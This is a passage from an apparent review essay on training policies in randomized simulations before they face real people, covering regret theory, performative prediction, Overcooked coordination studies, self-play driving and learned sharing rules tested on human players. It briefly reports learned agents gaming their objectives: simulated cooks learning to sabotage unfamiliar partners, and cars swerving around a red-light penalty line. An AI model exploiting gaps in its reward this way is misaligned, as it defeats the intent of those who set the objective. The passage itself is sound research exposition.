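Mutti and Tamar (2024), in *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a cleverer policy could identify the real version much faster. They assumed that the policy knows every version perfectly, and found that its total loss over repeated runs of a task must, in the worst case, grow at least in proportion to the number of versions, even when all of them are distinguishable. A planner with ten yes-or-no uncertainties has 1,024 versions, one for each combination of answers.

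The loss can grow more slowly if the set has more structure. If the 1,024 versions fall into 32 groups of 32, a policy can find the right group first and then the version within it. The factor in the upper bound then falls from M², about a million, to 32² + 32², or 2,048. If each test rules out half of the remaining versions, ten tests are enough to identify the real one. Some problems also have an action that reveals a lot whichever version is real. Mutti and Tamar give the example of lighting a torch before crossing unknown terrain in the dark.

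The evacuation may allow a similar test. If few cars leave a district after an order, residents may distrust the city or may have no cars. The traffic count is the same either way, but the city would need to send a messenger residents trust in the first case and buses in the second. Sending a few buses early would help to tell the two apart, because the buses would fill up if residents had no cars and stay mostly empty if they distrusted the city.

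Past data can also narrow the set before the policy runs. Fickinger and colleagues study a method that fits the distribution of parameters to records from the real system. They prove that, with enough data, the distribution concentrates on the true values, provided that the records include situations in which different values lead to different results. Otherwise, it concentrates on a group of versions that fit the records equally well, and more data of the same kind cannot separate them. For example, a city that has never sent buses cannot learn from more traffic counts whether residents lacked cars or lacked trust.

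Social problems meet this condition best when results arrive quickly and have few other possible causes. A transport agency that changes the timing of traffic lights can see the effect within days. When a government changes its schools, the results may take a decade to arrive, and by then the economy, the teachers and the government have also changed.

### Mistakes that can be undone

Now suppose the first choice between a and b is final, so the policy has to repeat it for all 100 steps. It loses nothing if it chose correctly and 100 points if it didn't, or 50 on average. Memory doesn't help because the policy has to choose before it has anything to remember.

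Chen and colleagues use a larger version of this example to prove that the gap can be of order H. The policy first chooses among M options, and only one leads to a state that earns points. The others lead to states that earn nothing and that the policy cannot leave. With ten options and 100 steps, the expected loss is 90 points. This happens even though the set includes reality and the trainers know every version perfectly, because the policy cannot tell the versions apart until it has chosen.

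To rule out such cases, the theorems assume that a policy can get from any state to any other within D steps on average. The bounds are proportional to D, so a mistake that takes a long time to correct also weakens the guarantee. A government can usually repeal a law, but if the repeal takes ten years, D is at least ten years.

Irreversible choices are less harmful when the policy can learn something first or has a safe option. If the policy could spend five steps finding out which world it is in before committing, it would lose only five points. If a third action earned 0.7 points per step in both worlds, the policy with the best average would choose it and lose 30 points instead of 50. This third action is a simple example of a robust plan because it is acceptable in both worlds, though best in neither.

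Nearly all theory about learning assumes that a learner can make up for any error later, as Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. In their example, a learner must choose between two unknown actions, one of which leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Without further information, no method can guarantee a good result.

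Their solution is to let the learner ask a mentor when it meets an unfamiliar situation. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) had shown that in general a learner either keeps asking or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The 2025 result is more hopeful. If experience carries over between similar situations, and the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn, the learner eventually does nearly as well as the mentor and asks less and less often. But how well the learner does still depends on how good the mentor is. A surgical robot can ask an experienced surgeon, but in a political crisis without precedent there may be nobody who knows the safe action.

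Adding a safety limit to the simulations does not fully solve the problem either. *SPiDR* (2025) considers policies that must keep a quantity such as damage below a limit. A policy can meet this limit on average across the randomized simulations and still exceed it in the real world. *SPiDR* proposes estimating how far the real value could exceed the simulated one, then keeping the simulated value at least that far below the limit. A planner could do the same with deaths in an evacuation, but would need a credible estimate of the simulator's error.

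Many public measures can be partly reversed. A city can try a bus timetable in one district and withdraw it after a month. But it can't bring back people who died because an order came too late, or easily rebuild an agency after its experienced staff have left. When mistakes are this hard to undo, the theorems give no reason to expect that adaptation during use will correct a plan that starts out wrong.

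### People who respond to the policy

The last assumption is that each version has fixed probabilities for what follows an action, regardless of which policy the trainers chose. This is easy to miss because it is part of the notation. In social terms, people can respond to what the city does, but not to the rule it uses to decide.

The model can represent people who respond to past actions, as long as the trainers include that response. For example, people might adjust to whatever they saw last, so that an action in the 100-step task earns a point only if it differs from the previous one. The best policy then alternates between a and b and earns 100 points. Training only in worlds A and B could instead produce either of two policies. The first tests a once, draws its conclusion and never reconsiders. The second repeats an action after a success and switches after a failure. Both lose half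 a point on average in training, so the planner has no reason from training to prefer either one. Among people who adjust, however, the first policy earns one point and then keeps failing, while the second earns 50.

People's responses to the policy itself are harder to include in a simulation. If a city announces that it will always send buses for those who stay behind, some residents may decide to wait for a bus even before the city responds to the fire. If a tax office inspects on a predictable schedule, firms can break the rules whenever no inspection is due. Economists make a similar objection, known as the Lucas critique, to models fitted to behaviour under an earlier public policy.

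Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide a way to write this down. They call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome that it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let θ stand for the settings of the bank's rule and D(θ) for the distribution of borrowers and outcomes that results when the bank uses it. (This D has nothing to do with the number of steps needed to undo a mistake.) The bank should then minimize

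PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

where ℓ measures the loss on each case. In ordinary training, θ affects only the loss, because the cases come from a fixed distribution. Here it also affects which cases occur. For domain randomization, this means that the real version depends on the policy. An average over a fixed set may therefore score each policy in worlds that would not exist if it were in force.

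People often deal with such effects by retraining. They use a rule, collect new data, fit the rule again and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this settles on a single rule if

ε < γ/β

where ε measures how strongly the distribution reacts to a change in the rule, while γ and β describe the shape of the loss. For a forecast of a single number scored by its squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. A change of one unit in the forecast must then shift the outcomes by less than one unit.

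Suppose a city forecasts what percentage of a district's residents will leave and sends buses to match. More buses persuade more people to go, so the actual figure is 30 percentage points plus half the forecast (ε = 0.5). If the city forecasts 30%, 45% leave. If it then forecasts 45%, 52.5% leave, and over several more rounds the forecast and the outcome converge on 60%. With stronger reactions, retraining may never settle. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is one half or more, and 1 whenever it is lower. The retrained forecast then alternates between 1 and 0 forever and is wrong each time. Drivers could produce this pattern by avoiding a road whenever it is forecast to be busy.

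A settled forecast may not be the best one for the city. At 60% the city's forecast is accurate, but if the city sent buses for everyone, 80% would leave. The forecast would be wrong by 20 points, but more people would be safe. Perdomo and colleagues call a settled forecast performatively stable and the best one performatively optimal. They prove that the two are close when the reaction is weak, but only for losses with a certain curvature. Squared error has this curvature, but a count of the people left behind does not.

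Retraining also requires repeated use in the real world. A bank can do this because it has thousands of new borrowers a month, but the city would need another fire for each round.

A forecast that nobody sees or acts on changes nothing, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) is too broad when it states that performative predictions occur whenever a model's prediction concerns people. The strength of people's reactions also varies widely. An ambulance's waiting location hardly affects who has a heart attack, so it is reasonable to assume fixed probabilities when placing ambulances. That assumption is much less reasonable for taxes, policing or public warnings, because people have a reason to find out the rule and adjust to it.

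### Writing the reactions as parameters

A defender of domain randomization can reply that trainers can vary people's reactions too. This works well in the 100-step task. If the trainers add the world in which people adjust to the last action, the policy can start with a and switch permanently to b if a fails. If a succeeds, the policy tries it again, and a failure on the second try shows that people are adjusting. The policy loses nothing in A and one point each in B and the new world, an average of two thirds of a point.

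Perdomo and colleagues' own simulation shows how a trainer could do this for a more realistic case. They started from real data on borrowers and let simulated applicants change some of their features, such as the number of credit lines, to look less risky. Each applicant weighed the benefit of a better score against the cost of the change. Under the formulas they chose, an applicant's best response is to shift each changeable feature by ε times its weight in the bank's rule. They varied ε to see when retraining settles. A trainer could instead draw ε at random and train the bank's rule on populations that range from barely adapting to adapting easily.

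So the reply is correct in principle. Perdomo and colleagues note that any problem of this type can be written as a reinforcement learning problem, the general class that includes training robot policies. But the simulation has to get the form of people's response right. In the credit simulation, doubling the weight doubles the shift. Real applicants might ignore small changes to the rule and then all copy the same trick from a website, and no value of ε would reproduce that. This is again a structural error, now in the rule that links the policy to people's behaviour. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) reports that all methods then available for finding the performatively optimal rule relied on strong assumptions about how outcomes respond.

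The simulated people also need access to the policy. Suppose people in the 100-step task know the policy and can make any action they predict fail. A policy that follows a fixed pattern scores 0, while one that tosses a coin scores 50 points on average, which is the best possible in that world. Training will not discover that tossing a coin is better if the simulated people respond only to past actions. They must respond to the current policy, so the program has to recompute their behaviour whenever training changes the policy.

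The theorems of Chen and colleagues do not extend to this case without further work. The averaging argument still holds, but it requires a policy that does well in every version of the environment. Their policy first tests the environment, then switches to the best policy for what it found. People who respond to the whole policy also respond to the plan to test them. If a tax office is lenient for a year to see how firms behave, it will see how they behave when they expect the leniency to end. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field's aim as finding algorithms whose models work well on the distributions those models bring about, and a planner would need that kind of guarantee here.

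Finally, the framework of Perdomo and colleagues assumes that using the same rule twice produces the same response. Residents who evacuated for a fire that never came may stay home the next time, even if the city's rule is the same. A planner can give the simulated residents a memory of false alarms, with parameters for how quickly they lose and regain trust. Each addition increases the number of versions of the simulation that the policy has to tell apart, and it gets few chances to do so in a district that burns once in a generation.

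## Games and traffic: training against varied simulated people

The theorems specify what a simulation of people must include, but only experiments can show whether anyone can build simulated people varied enough to prepare a policy for real ones. The most direct experiments use a cooperative cooking game, because researchers can easily pair the trained policy with dozens of human players. Simulated traffic is closer to ordinary social life, but researchers mostly test policies in it against recorded or scripted road users.

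### Private conventions

In the game Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen. They put ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it. Both receive the same points, so neither gains by hindering the other. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stay put, or use whatever is in front of them.

The simplest way to train a policy for this game is self-play, in which the policy practises with a copy of itself. Policies trained this way have beaten professionals at competitive games, but *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) explains why cooperation is different. A sound strategy in a two-player contest holds up against any opponent, but a cooperative game can have many equally good solutions, and the partners have to choose the same one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example,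 both cooks can walk clockwise or both anticlockwise. Two copies of a policy settle on one direction during training and hardly ever encounter the other. When a human walks the other way, the policy keeps to its usual direction and the two block each other.

Such a policy has trained in a single, unvaried simulation, like the puck-pushing arm that failed all its real trials. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, write the remedy as an average over partners:

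J(π) = the average of V(π, μ_z) over partners z

z stands for a partner's style (skill, habits, reaction speed), μ_z is how a partner with that style plays, and V is the pair's expected score. As with the puck, training maximizes the average score, but the simulations vary the partner instead of mass and friction. z is hard to specify because nobody knows which numbers describe a cook's style of play.

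### Ways of randomizing a partner

Fictitious Co-Play, a 2021 method, varies the skill of the simulated partners. It trains several partners by self-play from different random starting points and keeps earlier snapshots of each to represent weaker players. Liang and colleagues' version has eight partners with three snapshots each, or 24 in all.

Partners trained from different starting points may still learn the same convention. Maximum-entropy populations therefore give partners extra reward for actions that the pool as a whole seldom takes. CoMeDi, a 2023 method, goes further by training each new partner to do well with its own copy but badly with the partners already in the pool. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani, 2025) describes a side effect of such training: partners can learn to recognize a stranger and then sabotage the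 game. CoMeDi counters this by also training partners to continue playing properly from situations that mixed pairs have reached.

All these partners still try to earn the game's points, but a person may want something else. Yu and colleagues built a kitchen in which the tomatoes are far from the pots, so onion soup is the efficient choice. Every partner trained by Fictitious Co-Play cooked only onions. When the final policy was paired with a player who preferred tomatoes, it dropped onions into the tomato soup and made it worthless.

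Yu and colleagues' solution was to randomize what the partner wants:

1. They listed events in the game, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup.
2. They drew a random weight for each event. The weighted sum of events became a partner's hidden goal, so a high weight on tomatoes produced a tomato lover.
3. They trained each such partner alongside a second player who pursued the real score.
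4. They discarded partners whose behaviour resembled that of others, and filled half of the pool of 36 with partners from the maximum-entropy method.
5. They trained the final policy with partners drawn at random from this pool.

They also proved that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden goal leads to it. The proof doesn't cover people who change their play in response to their partner, and it allows any goal, while their program could only draw goals that combine the listed events. The weights are parameters with ranges, but somebody who knows the game has to write the list.

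Liang and colleagues avoided that list by learning the partner's parameters from recorded games. One neural network compressed each recording into 16 numbers that describe a player's style. A second network used these numbers and the game so far to predict the player's next action. After training, the program could draw 16 new numbers for each practice game to create a new partner, often a blend of those in the recordings. Most of the recordings came from simulated partners, with about 100,000 games for each pool. In one variant, the team adjusted the second network using a few dozen recordings of people, then drew numbers near the average human style. This resembles the robotics practice of measuring first and randomizing around the measurement.

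### Scores with real people

Liang and colleagues recruited 80 people online to play 60-second games with nine policies in two complicated kitchens. Counter Circuit is a ring around a central counter, and players can pass items over the counter. Multi-strategy Counter adds tomatoes and a choice of soups. The table gives the average points per game. "Direct" means the policy trained with the pool itself, or with a program that imitated the recorded people. "Generated" means it trained with partners drawn from the generative model.

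| Source of the training partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, generated | Multi-strategy, direct | Multi-strategy, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| CoMeDi | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Recordings of people | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |
| Maximum-entropy population and recordings of people | – | 91 | – | 93 |

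The choice of partners made a large difference, since every policy played the same game with people from the same group. In Counter Circuit, the best policy scored three and a half times as much as the one trained by Fictitious Co-Play. The combination of simulated variety and human recordings came out on top in both kitchens. It beat the strongest "direct" policy by 20% in Counter Circuit and by 9% in Multi-strategy Counter, though chance could explain the smaller gain. (The article's text gives gains of 60% and 43%, which do not match its own table of scores.)

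CoMeDi's results show how much depends on which strategies the partner pool covers. In Multi-strategy Counter, mixing onion and tomato strategies can make a game unrecoverable. CoMeDi tends to avoid partners who could cause this, and the partners in its pool never learned to use tomatoes. The generative model trained on that pool blended the recorded styles but never used tomatoes either, so its policy scored only 35.

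Yu and colleagues tested a policy trained on hidden goals with 60 volunteers in five groups, each assigned one kitchen. They compared it with policies from Fictitious Co-Play, maximum-entropy populations and a third method that rewards partners for taking different paths. The volunteers first played freely and ranked the policies by helpfulness, and they clearly preferred the one trained on hidden goals. They then tried to score as high as possible. In a kitchen with several kinds of order, volunteers playing with this policy averaged 383 points, compared with 317 to 324 with the others. In two simple onion-only kitchens, all the methods did about equally well.

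In the kitchen with distant tomatoes, the policy trained on hidden goals correctly added tomatoes to a partner's tomato soup 1.4 times per game on average, while the other policies never did. It scored 340 with people who cooked onions, within the others' range of 325 to 344, so learning to help partners who preferred tomatoes lowered its score with onion cooks little, if at all. But each group had only about 12 people, and all participants were between 18 and 30.

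People also adapt to the policy. Liang and colleagues' players scored higher the more games they had played, and half described themselves as new to Overcooked. A patient human can work around a bad partner by doing most of the cooking, which raises the scores of bad policies and hides some of the differences between policies. This is one reason both teams also asked players for their opinions. Overcooked is also an easy case of an environment that reacts to the policy, because people who share the policy's goal react in ways that help it.

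### Scores with stand-ins for people

Testing with people is slow, so researchers usually test policies on a simulated person first, often a program trained to imitate a small set of recorded games. Yu and colleagues found that such programs cover only a narrow range of human play. Liang and colleagues found the same when they mapped the styles of recorded players and their imitators.

A test with these imitators can therefore rank policies wrongly. In Counter Circuit, Yu and colleagues' policy, trained on hidden goals, scored about 107 with an imitator, and the maximum-entropy policy scored about 110, which suggests that hidden goals added nothing. With people in the same kitchen, Yu and colleagues' policy was clearly better. Liang and colleagues saw a larger reversal. A policy trained with one imitator did as well as their best method when both were tested with a separately trained imitator.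 With people in Counter Circuit, it scored 54 and their best method scored 91. The tests with imitators had mostly measured how well a policy suited imitators, much as the robot hand's simulated test had favoured the hand-set ranges.

Scripted partners can instead exaggerate a policy's advantage. Yu and colleagues wrote one that only put tomatoes in the pot. In the kitchen with distant tomatoes, their policy scored 278 with this partner, while the other policies scored 16 to 23. Its advantage with human partners was never close to this large, because few people are so single-minded. Scripts can show whether a policy fails completely with some kind of partner, but not how common such partners are.

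Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, used scripted tests to find how many kinds of partner a training pool needs. A language model wrote the training partners as short programs. Policies trained with one or two kinds scored close to zero with at least one of the test partners. With three or more kinds, the worst score improved sharply, and the average levelled off after four. A handful of kinds may therefore be enough in a simple kitchen with few jobs to divide. The team did not test the policies with people.

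### Varied partners in varied kitchens

Nearly all of these methods train and test in the same kitchen. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the partner and the kitchen. They first trained partners by self-play across thousands of computer-generated layouts, with the onions, pots and delivery points in different places. They then trained a policy with six of these partners, including early, middle and late snapshots of each, again across many layouts. The policy also had to predict the next state of the game, which requires some idea of what the partner will do.

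In the human test, 73 people each played with six policies in one of two kitchens. Zhang and colleagues compared their policy with methods including Fictitious Co-Play, maximum-entropy populations, CoMeDi and self-play across many layouts with no pool of partners. Their policy scored significantly higher than all the others in both kitchens, and players rated it the most adaptable. It had never trained in either kitchen, while the single-kitchen methods had trained separately in each.

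A simpler game, in which two players had to meet at one of two goals, helps to explain why training should vary both the partners and the environment. Policies trained with fixed goal positions failed when the goals moved, however varied their partners had been. The policy trained by self-play across many positions coped with new positions, but when its partners were also unfamiliar, it scored only about half as much as the policy trained with varied positions and partners. A planner who varies a simulated city's roads but not its residents, or the reverse, should expect similar weaknesses.

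More variety among partners is not always better. Measured by how differently the partners act in the same situation, Zhang and colleagues' pool was the least varied (0.30) and CoMeDi's the most (0.43). Near-duplicates can also do harm. When Yu and colleagues skipped the step that removes them, the pool grew from 36 to 54 partners, but the policy did worse with imitators in two kitchens. A pool needs partners whose differences call for different responses from the policy, and a general measure of variety may miss those differences.

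Zhang and colleagues' policy also adapted during use. A simple classifier given only the policy's memory could tell whether a simulated partner was an early, middle or late snapshot, and it became more accurate as the game went on. In games with people, the classifier's estimates loosely tracked how experienced the players said they were. The policy used this information. In one situation, it could put its onion in a nearby pot that would still need another, or walk to a pot that needed only one more to start cooking. It usually chose the nearby pot with a skilled partner, who could be expected to add the missing onion, and the other pot with a beginner.

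### Road users with random manners

Driving involves more people than cooking in a shared kitchen, and they want different things. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated traffic without human driving data. Their simulator, Gigaflow, produces 42 years of driving experience per hour on a single computer with eight GPUs.

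The same neural network controls every car, cyclist and pedestrian in Gigaflow. According to *SHRED* (2026), the variety comes mainly from extra inputs that specify what kind of road user the network is controlling. Each road user gets its own destination and its own weights for the parts of the score, such as avoiding collisions, driving comfortably and keeping to the centre of the lane. A road user that loses few points for a collision will take more risks. The program also varies how strongly vehicles accelerate and steer. As with Yu and colleagues' cooks, it randomizes what people want, and their behaviour develops through training.

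Gigaflow's policy then did well in other teams' simulators:

- On three sets of routes in the simulator CARLA, it scored 92 to 99 out of 100. Gigaflow's training maps were variants of CARLA's, so the roads were not entirely new to it.
- On Waymax, which uses recorded scenes from real roads, it collided in 0.43% of scenes. A replay of the original human drive collided in 0.61%, but a replay cannot brake when the traffic around it behaves differently from the recording.
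- On nuPlan, another benchmark based on real scenes, it scored 93.8. The best planner with hand-written rules scored 92.3.

The policy trained on artificial maps, so its success on real street layouts is good evidence that it generalizes. But scripted programs drove the other vehicles in Waymax, and no human took part in any of these tests. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reported more than 3 million km between collisions or departures from the road, but this was in self-play, where every road user follows the same policy.

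In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) point out that Gigaflow has no building sites, crashed vehicles or pedestrians who cross in the middle of a block. Their team at Applied Intuition kept the random weights and added scripted versions of all three to maps of real cities. Their policy scored 94.2 on nuPlan, slightly higher than Gigaflow's, and also ranked first on a benchmark of rare situations. Somebody had to think of each situation and program it, which is feasible for roads because a century of traffic accidents has shown which situations to include.

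### Rules that the score left out

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to build a similar system for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and scored only 17 to 30 on the CARLA routes. We can learn more about social rules from their close examination of the failures than we could have from a higher score.

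They first checked whether the random weights produced different drivers. Each driver's collision weight ranged from 0 to 1, and drivers with a weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, so a low weight did make drivers more careless. Drivers with a very low weight for leaving the road left it more often, but above 0.25 the weight made no difference. A uniform draw from 0 to 1 therefore produced mostly identical drivers in this respect. A planner who varies residents' trust in the city from 0 to 1 could have the same problem without noticing it.

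Random weights also could not correct errors in the score. The team represented a red light as a line across the lane that enters the junction, with a penalty for crossing it. Some cars learned to swerve into the oncoming lane and drive around the line. The gap beside the line is a structural error, since a driver who goes around gets no penalty, however large its weight. These swerves accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the team reviewed, and most of the rest arose because CARLA defines a violation differently. The failure is not inevitable, since Gigaflow's policy almost never ran red lights although its score was apparently very similar.

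The team set no penalty for ignoring stop signs, because its map did not distinguish them from give-way signs. They hoped the cars would learn to give way without one. They then staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, contrary to the rule. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome of only one encounter, so the cars had learned to avoid each other without relying on the lines. This works when every car runs the same policy, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

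When a pedestrian was waiting at a crossing, the car stopped in 39% of cases. When one was already walking across, the car usually passed behind them, but in 15% of cases it drove in front of them. These are again private conventions, about right of way. The simulated drivers differed in how much weight they gave to crashes and red lights, but none had learned that traffic from a side road gives way, because the score didn't depend on it.

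### Half an hour of human driving

*SPACeR* (2025) also names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. Human data can supply the missing conventions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how much data this takes. They trained a small network to imitate recorded human drivers, then trained a new policy by self-play with a penalty for straying too far from the imitator's choices. The policy otherwise gained one point for reaching the destination and lost one for a collision or for leaving the road. They tested each policy among replays of real traffic in 10,000 new scenes.

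| Training | Human data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | none | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with imitator | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with imitator | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with imitator | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with imitator | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Imitation only | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% |
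| Imitation only | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of human data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data hardly reduced them further. Imitation alone did worse, even with 52 days of data. The best policy's at-fault collisions were also milder, with 2% changing a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with 23% for the policy trained without human data. The policies trained with human data kept larger gaps and took longer to arrive. But they left the road about twice as often as the policy trained without it, and ten minutes of data raised total collisions.

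The self-play baseline lacked Gigaflow's randomized driving styles and detailed reward function. The experiment therefore shows that a little human data greatly improves plain self-play, but not that adding human data works better than well-designed randomization. Liang and colleagues' results suggest that human data and randomization work well together.

The "people" in this test were also recordings, which cannot brake or get out of the way. Cornelisse and colleagues trained another set of policies directly against such recordings. These policies had at-fault collisions in 0.2–0.3% of the replayed scenes, but in 0.8–1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves, which do react. They had learned to drive among recordings, and a planner who rehearsed only against records of past evacuations would risk the same mistake, because the people in those records cannot respond to a new plan.

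### Why the variety was enough

The cooking experiments are the best evidence so far that a policy trained with varied simulated people can work with real ones. They had several advantages that a planner would usually lack.

The human test used the same kitchen program as training, so only the partner and, for Zhang and colleagues, the layout were uncertain. Human players had the same six actions as simulated ones and could not leave the kitchen or change the recipe. They also knew how the game awarded points and mostly wanted to earn them. Even the players who preferred tomatoes wanted something on Yu and colleagues' list of events. People therefore differed only within limits that the researchers could write down in advance.

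The game also favoured adaptation during use, because 60 seconds gave the policy many moves in which to infer what its partner was like, and a wrong move usually lost no more than one soup. The researchers could also learn from failures cheaply. Zhang and colleagues paid each participant $11, or about $800 in total, to find out which of six methods worked best with people.

Driving has some of the same advantages. Traffic law is written down, a car can do little except steer, accelerate and brake, and most drivers want to arrive safely. But drivers also depend on shared expectations about who goes first, and self-play did not discover these expectations when the score left them out. Some can be added as rules, though Sisask and colleagues could not find a general way to compute whether a car had properly given way at a stop line. The working habits of two emergency agencies will be harder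 to define than giving way.

In the evacuation, the method could cover residents' choices among known actions. A planner could give simulated households random weights on saving property, fetching children from school and staying with neighbours, then train the plan against all of them. This would probably produce more realistic variety than a single compliance rate, and interviews after past fires could help keep the weights close to those of real people. It would not prepare the plan for residents who act in ways the simulator does not allow, such as driving back in through the outbound lanes to rescue horses. It also depends on residents and the city wanting roughly the same outcome, which is less likely when a public measure takes money or freedom from some people to benefit others.

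## Rules designed on simulated players and tried on real groups

Unlike the cooks in Overcooked, people under a tax or a sharing rule can gain at one another's expense, and they can respond by working or contributing less. Several teams have studied this on a small scale by training a rule for dividing money on simulated players, then applying it to groups of real people who play for cash. Here the rule is the policy, and the players are the environment that reacts to it.

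### A sharing rule that had to win votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, used an investment game for four players. In each of 10 rounds, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive between 2 and 10 each. Players put some of their coins into a common fund and keep the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it. The team, at the AI company DeepMind, compared its learned rule with three standard ones:

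- Equal shares: everybody gets a quarter of the fund. A contributed coin brings its owner back only 0.4 coins, so it pays to contribute nothing.
- By contribution: everybody gets back their own contribution plus 60%.
- By effort: payouts depend on the fraction of their coins that players contribute, so giving 1 coin out of 2 earns as much as giving 5 out of 10.

The simulated players were neural networks trained to imitate people. They learned to predict a player's next contribution from pilot games that about 4,000 people had played under various rules and starting amounts. The simulated players voted according to a simple formula that favoured whichever rule had paid them more relative to their starting coins.

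Training then adjusted the rule to win as many simulated votes as possible against the by-effort rule, which had won a simulated tournament of hand-written rules. The program also varied the poorer players' coins over eight amounts, more than the test would use, because this helped keep the rule from fitting a few cases too closely.

In the main test, 2,508 new people played under the learned rule and one rival rule, then voted on which to play again for money. The table shows the percentage who voted for the learned rule.

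| Coins of each poorer player | Against equal shares: simulated | People | Against by contribution: simulated | People | Against by effort: simulated | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61 | 57 | 61 | 62 | 51 | 44 |
| 4 | 62 | 70 | 55 | 67 | 51 | 52 |
| 6 | 64 | 63 | 53 | 58 | 52 | 58 |
| 8 | 64 | 69 | 52 | 58 | 52 | 51 |
| 10 | 68 | 71 | 52 | 60 | 52 | 65 |

Overall, the learned rule won 66% of real votes against equal shares, 61% against the by-contribution rule and about 54% against the by-effort rule. The simulation ranked the rival rules correctly but underestimated the learned rule's margins. It also did not predict how much inequality mattered. It predicted a narrow win over the by-effort rule in every condition, but the learned rule's real share of votes ranged from 44% in the most unequal groups to 65% in the equal ones. Chance explains some of this spread, and the team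 found no reliable preference either way in the two most unequal conditions combined.

The learned rule resembles the by-effort rule but pays almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half their coins. To compare it with human judgement, the team trained 61 former players to divide the fund by hand and paid them £2 for every vote they won. Of the new players who tried both methods, 63% preferred the learned rule.

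### Invented players and imitated ones

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues also tested whether they needed human data. They trained a second rule on simulated players, who raised or lowered their contributions to increase their own earnings. The program applied domain randomization to human traits by drawing each player's learning speed and initial generosity at random. The team compared several sets of ranges for the two traits and kept the set whose rule worked best with players drawn from the others.

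Among 736 real people, this second rule got 43% of the vote against the rule trained on imitators. When the starting coins were unequal, it gave most of the fund to the three poorer players, who had three of the four votes. The richer player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everybody. With equal coins, the two rules were about tied. The random traits apparently covered real behaviour when coins were equal, but not how a richer player reacts to getting little back. A rule can therefore work on every simulated population its designers try and still do worse with real people.

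*The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) had more success with simulated players. These players began with random contributions and adjusted them over 10 rounds to earn more, again without human data. In training, the team scored the rule on the group's total earnings while the players learned. The team then recruited 236 groups of four people, and each group played under two of the rules in the comparison. The learned rule produced higher earnings than the four simple alternatives, as it had in simulation. But 39% of the responses came from programs that made random choices in place of people who had dropped out. The team excluded those responses from the analysis, but the remaining players had been reacting to them.

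The different goals may explain why invented players were good enough here. Every contributed coin becomes 1.6 coins, so total earnings depend only on how much people contribute, and the rule mainly has to reward contributing. A rule meant to win votes must also account for how much a richer player will give up before withdrawing. *The Good Shepherd* did not include a rule trained on human data, so such data might have improved its result too.

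### Simulated players that go out of date

Simulated players that imitate people copy how they behaved under earlier rules, but people may behave differently under a new one. To address this, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) repeated the process seven times in *HCMD-zero*. In each cycle, they recruited people to play under the current rule, refitted the simulated players to all the data so far, and improved the rule by making it compete with copies of itself. This resembles the retraining that Perdomo and colleagues analysed.

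The simulated players from early cycles predicted people's behaviour less and less well in later cycles, as one would expect in an environment that reacts, though the later models also had more data to learn from. The final rule won 54.3% of votes against the by-effort rule, a margin that could just about be due to chance. It closely resembled the earlier learned rule but needed about a quarter as many recorded games.

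The seven cycles involved 1,656 people and cost about $40,000. They also tested unfinished rules on participants, which does little harm when only a few coins are at stake. The team warns that the method in this form is suitable only where such trials are safe.

### Keeping a shared field alive

In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), the shared resource can run out. A manager controls a field of up to 200 flowers and hands some to four players each round. Players keep part of what they receive as earnings and return the rest, which grows by 40%. The field lasts indefinitely if every player keeps about 29%, but each player earns more at first by keeping more. In one example round, the players received 50 flowers each and returned 42 in total, so the field shrank from 200 flowers to 59.

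The simulated players imitated people from 537 recorded games. In many of those games, the manager followed this rule:

offer to player i = w · R/4 + (1 − w) · R · cᵢ/C

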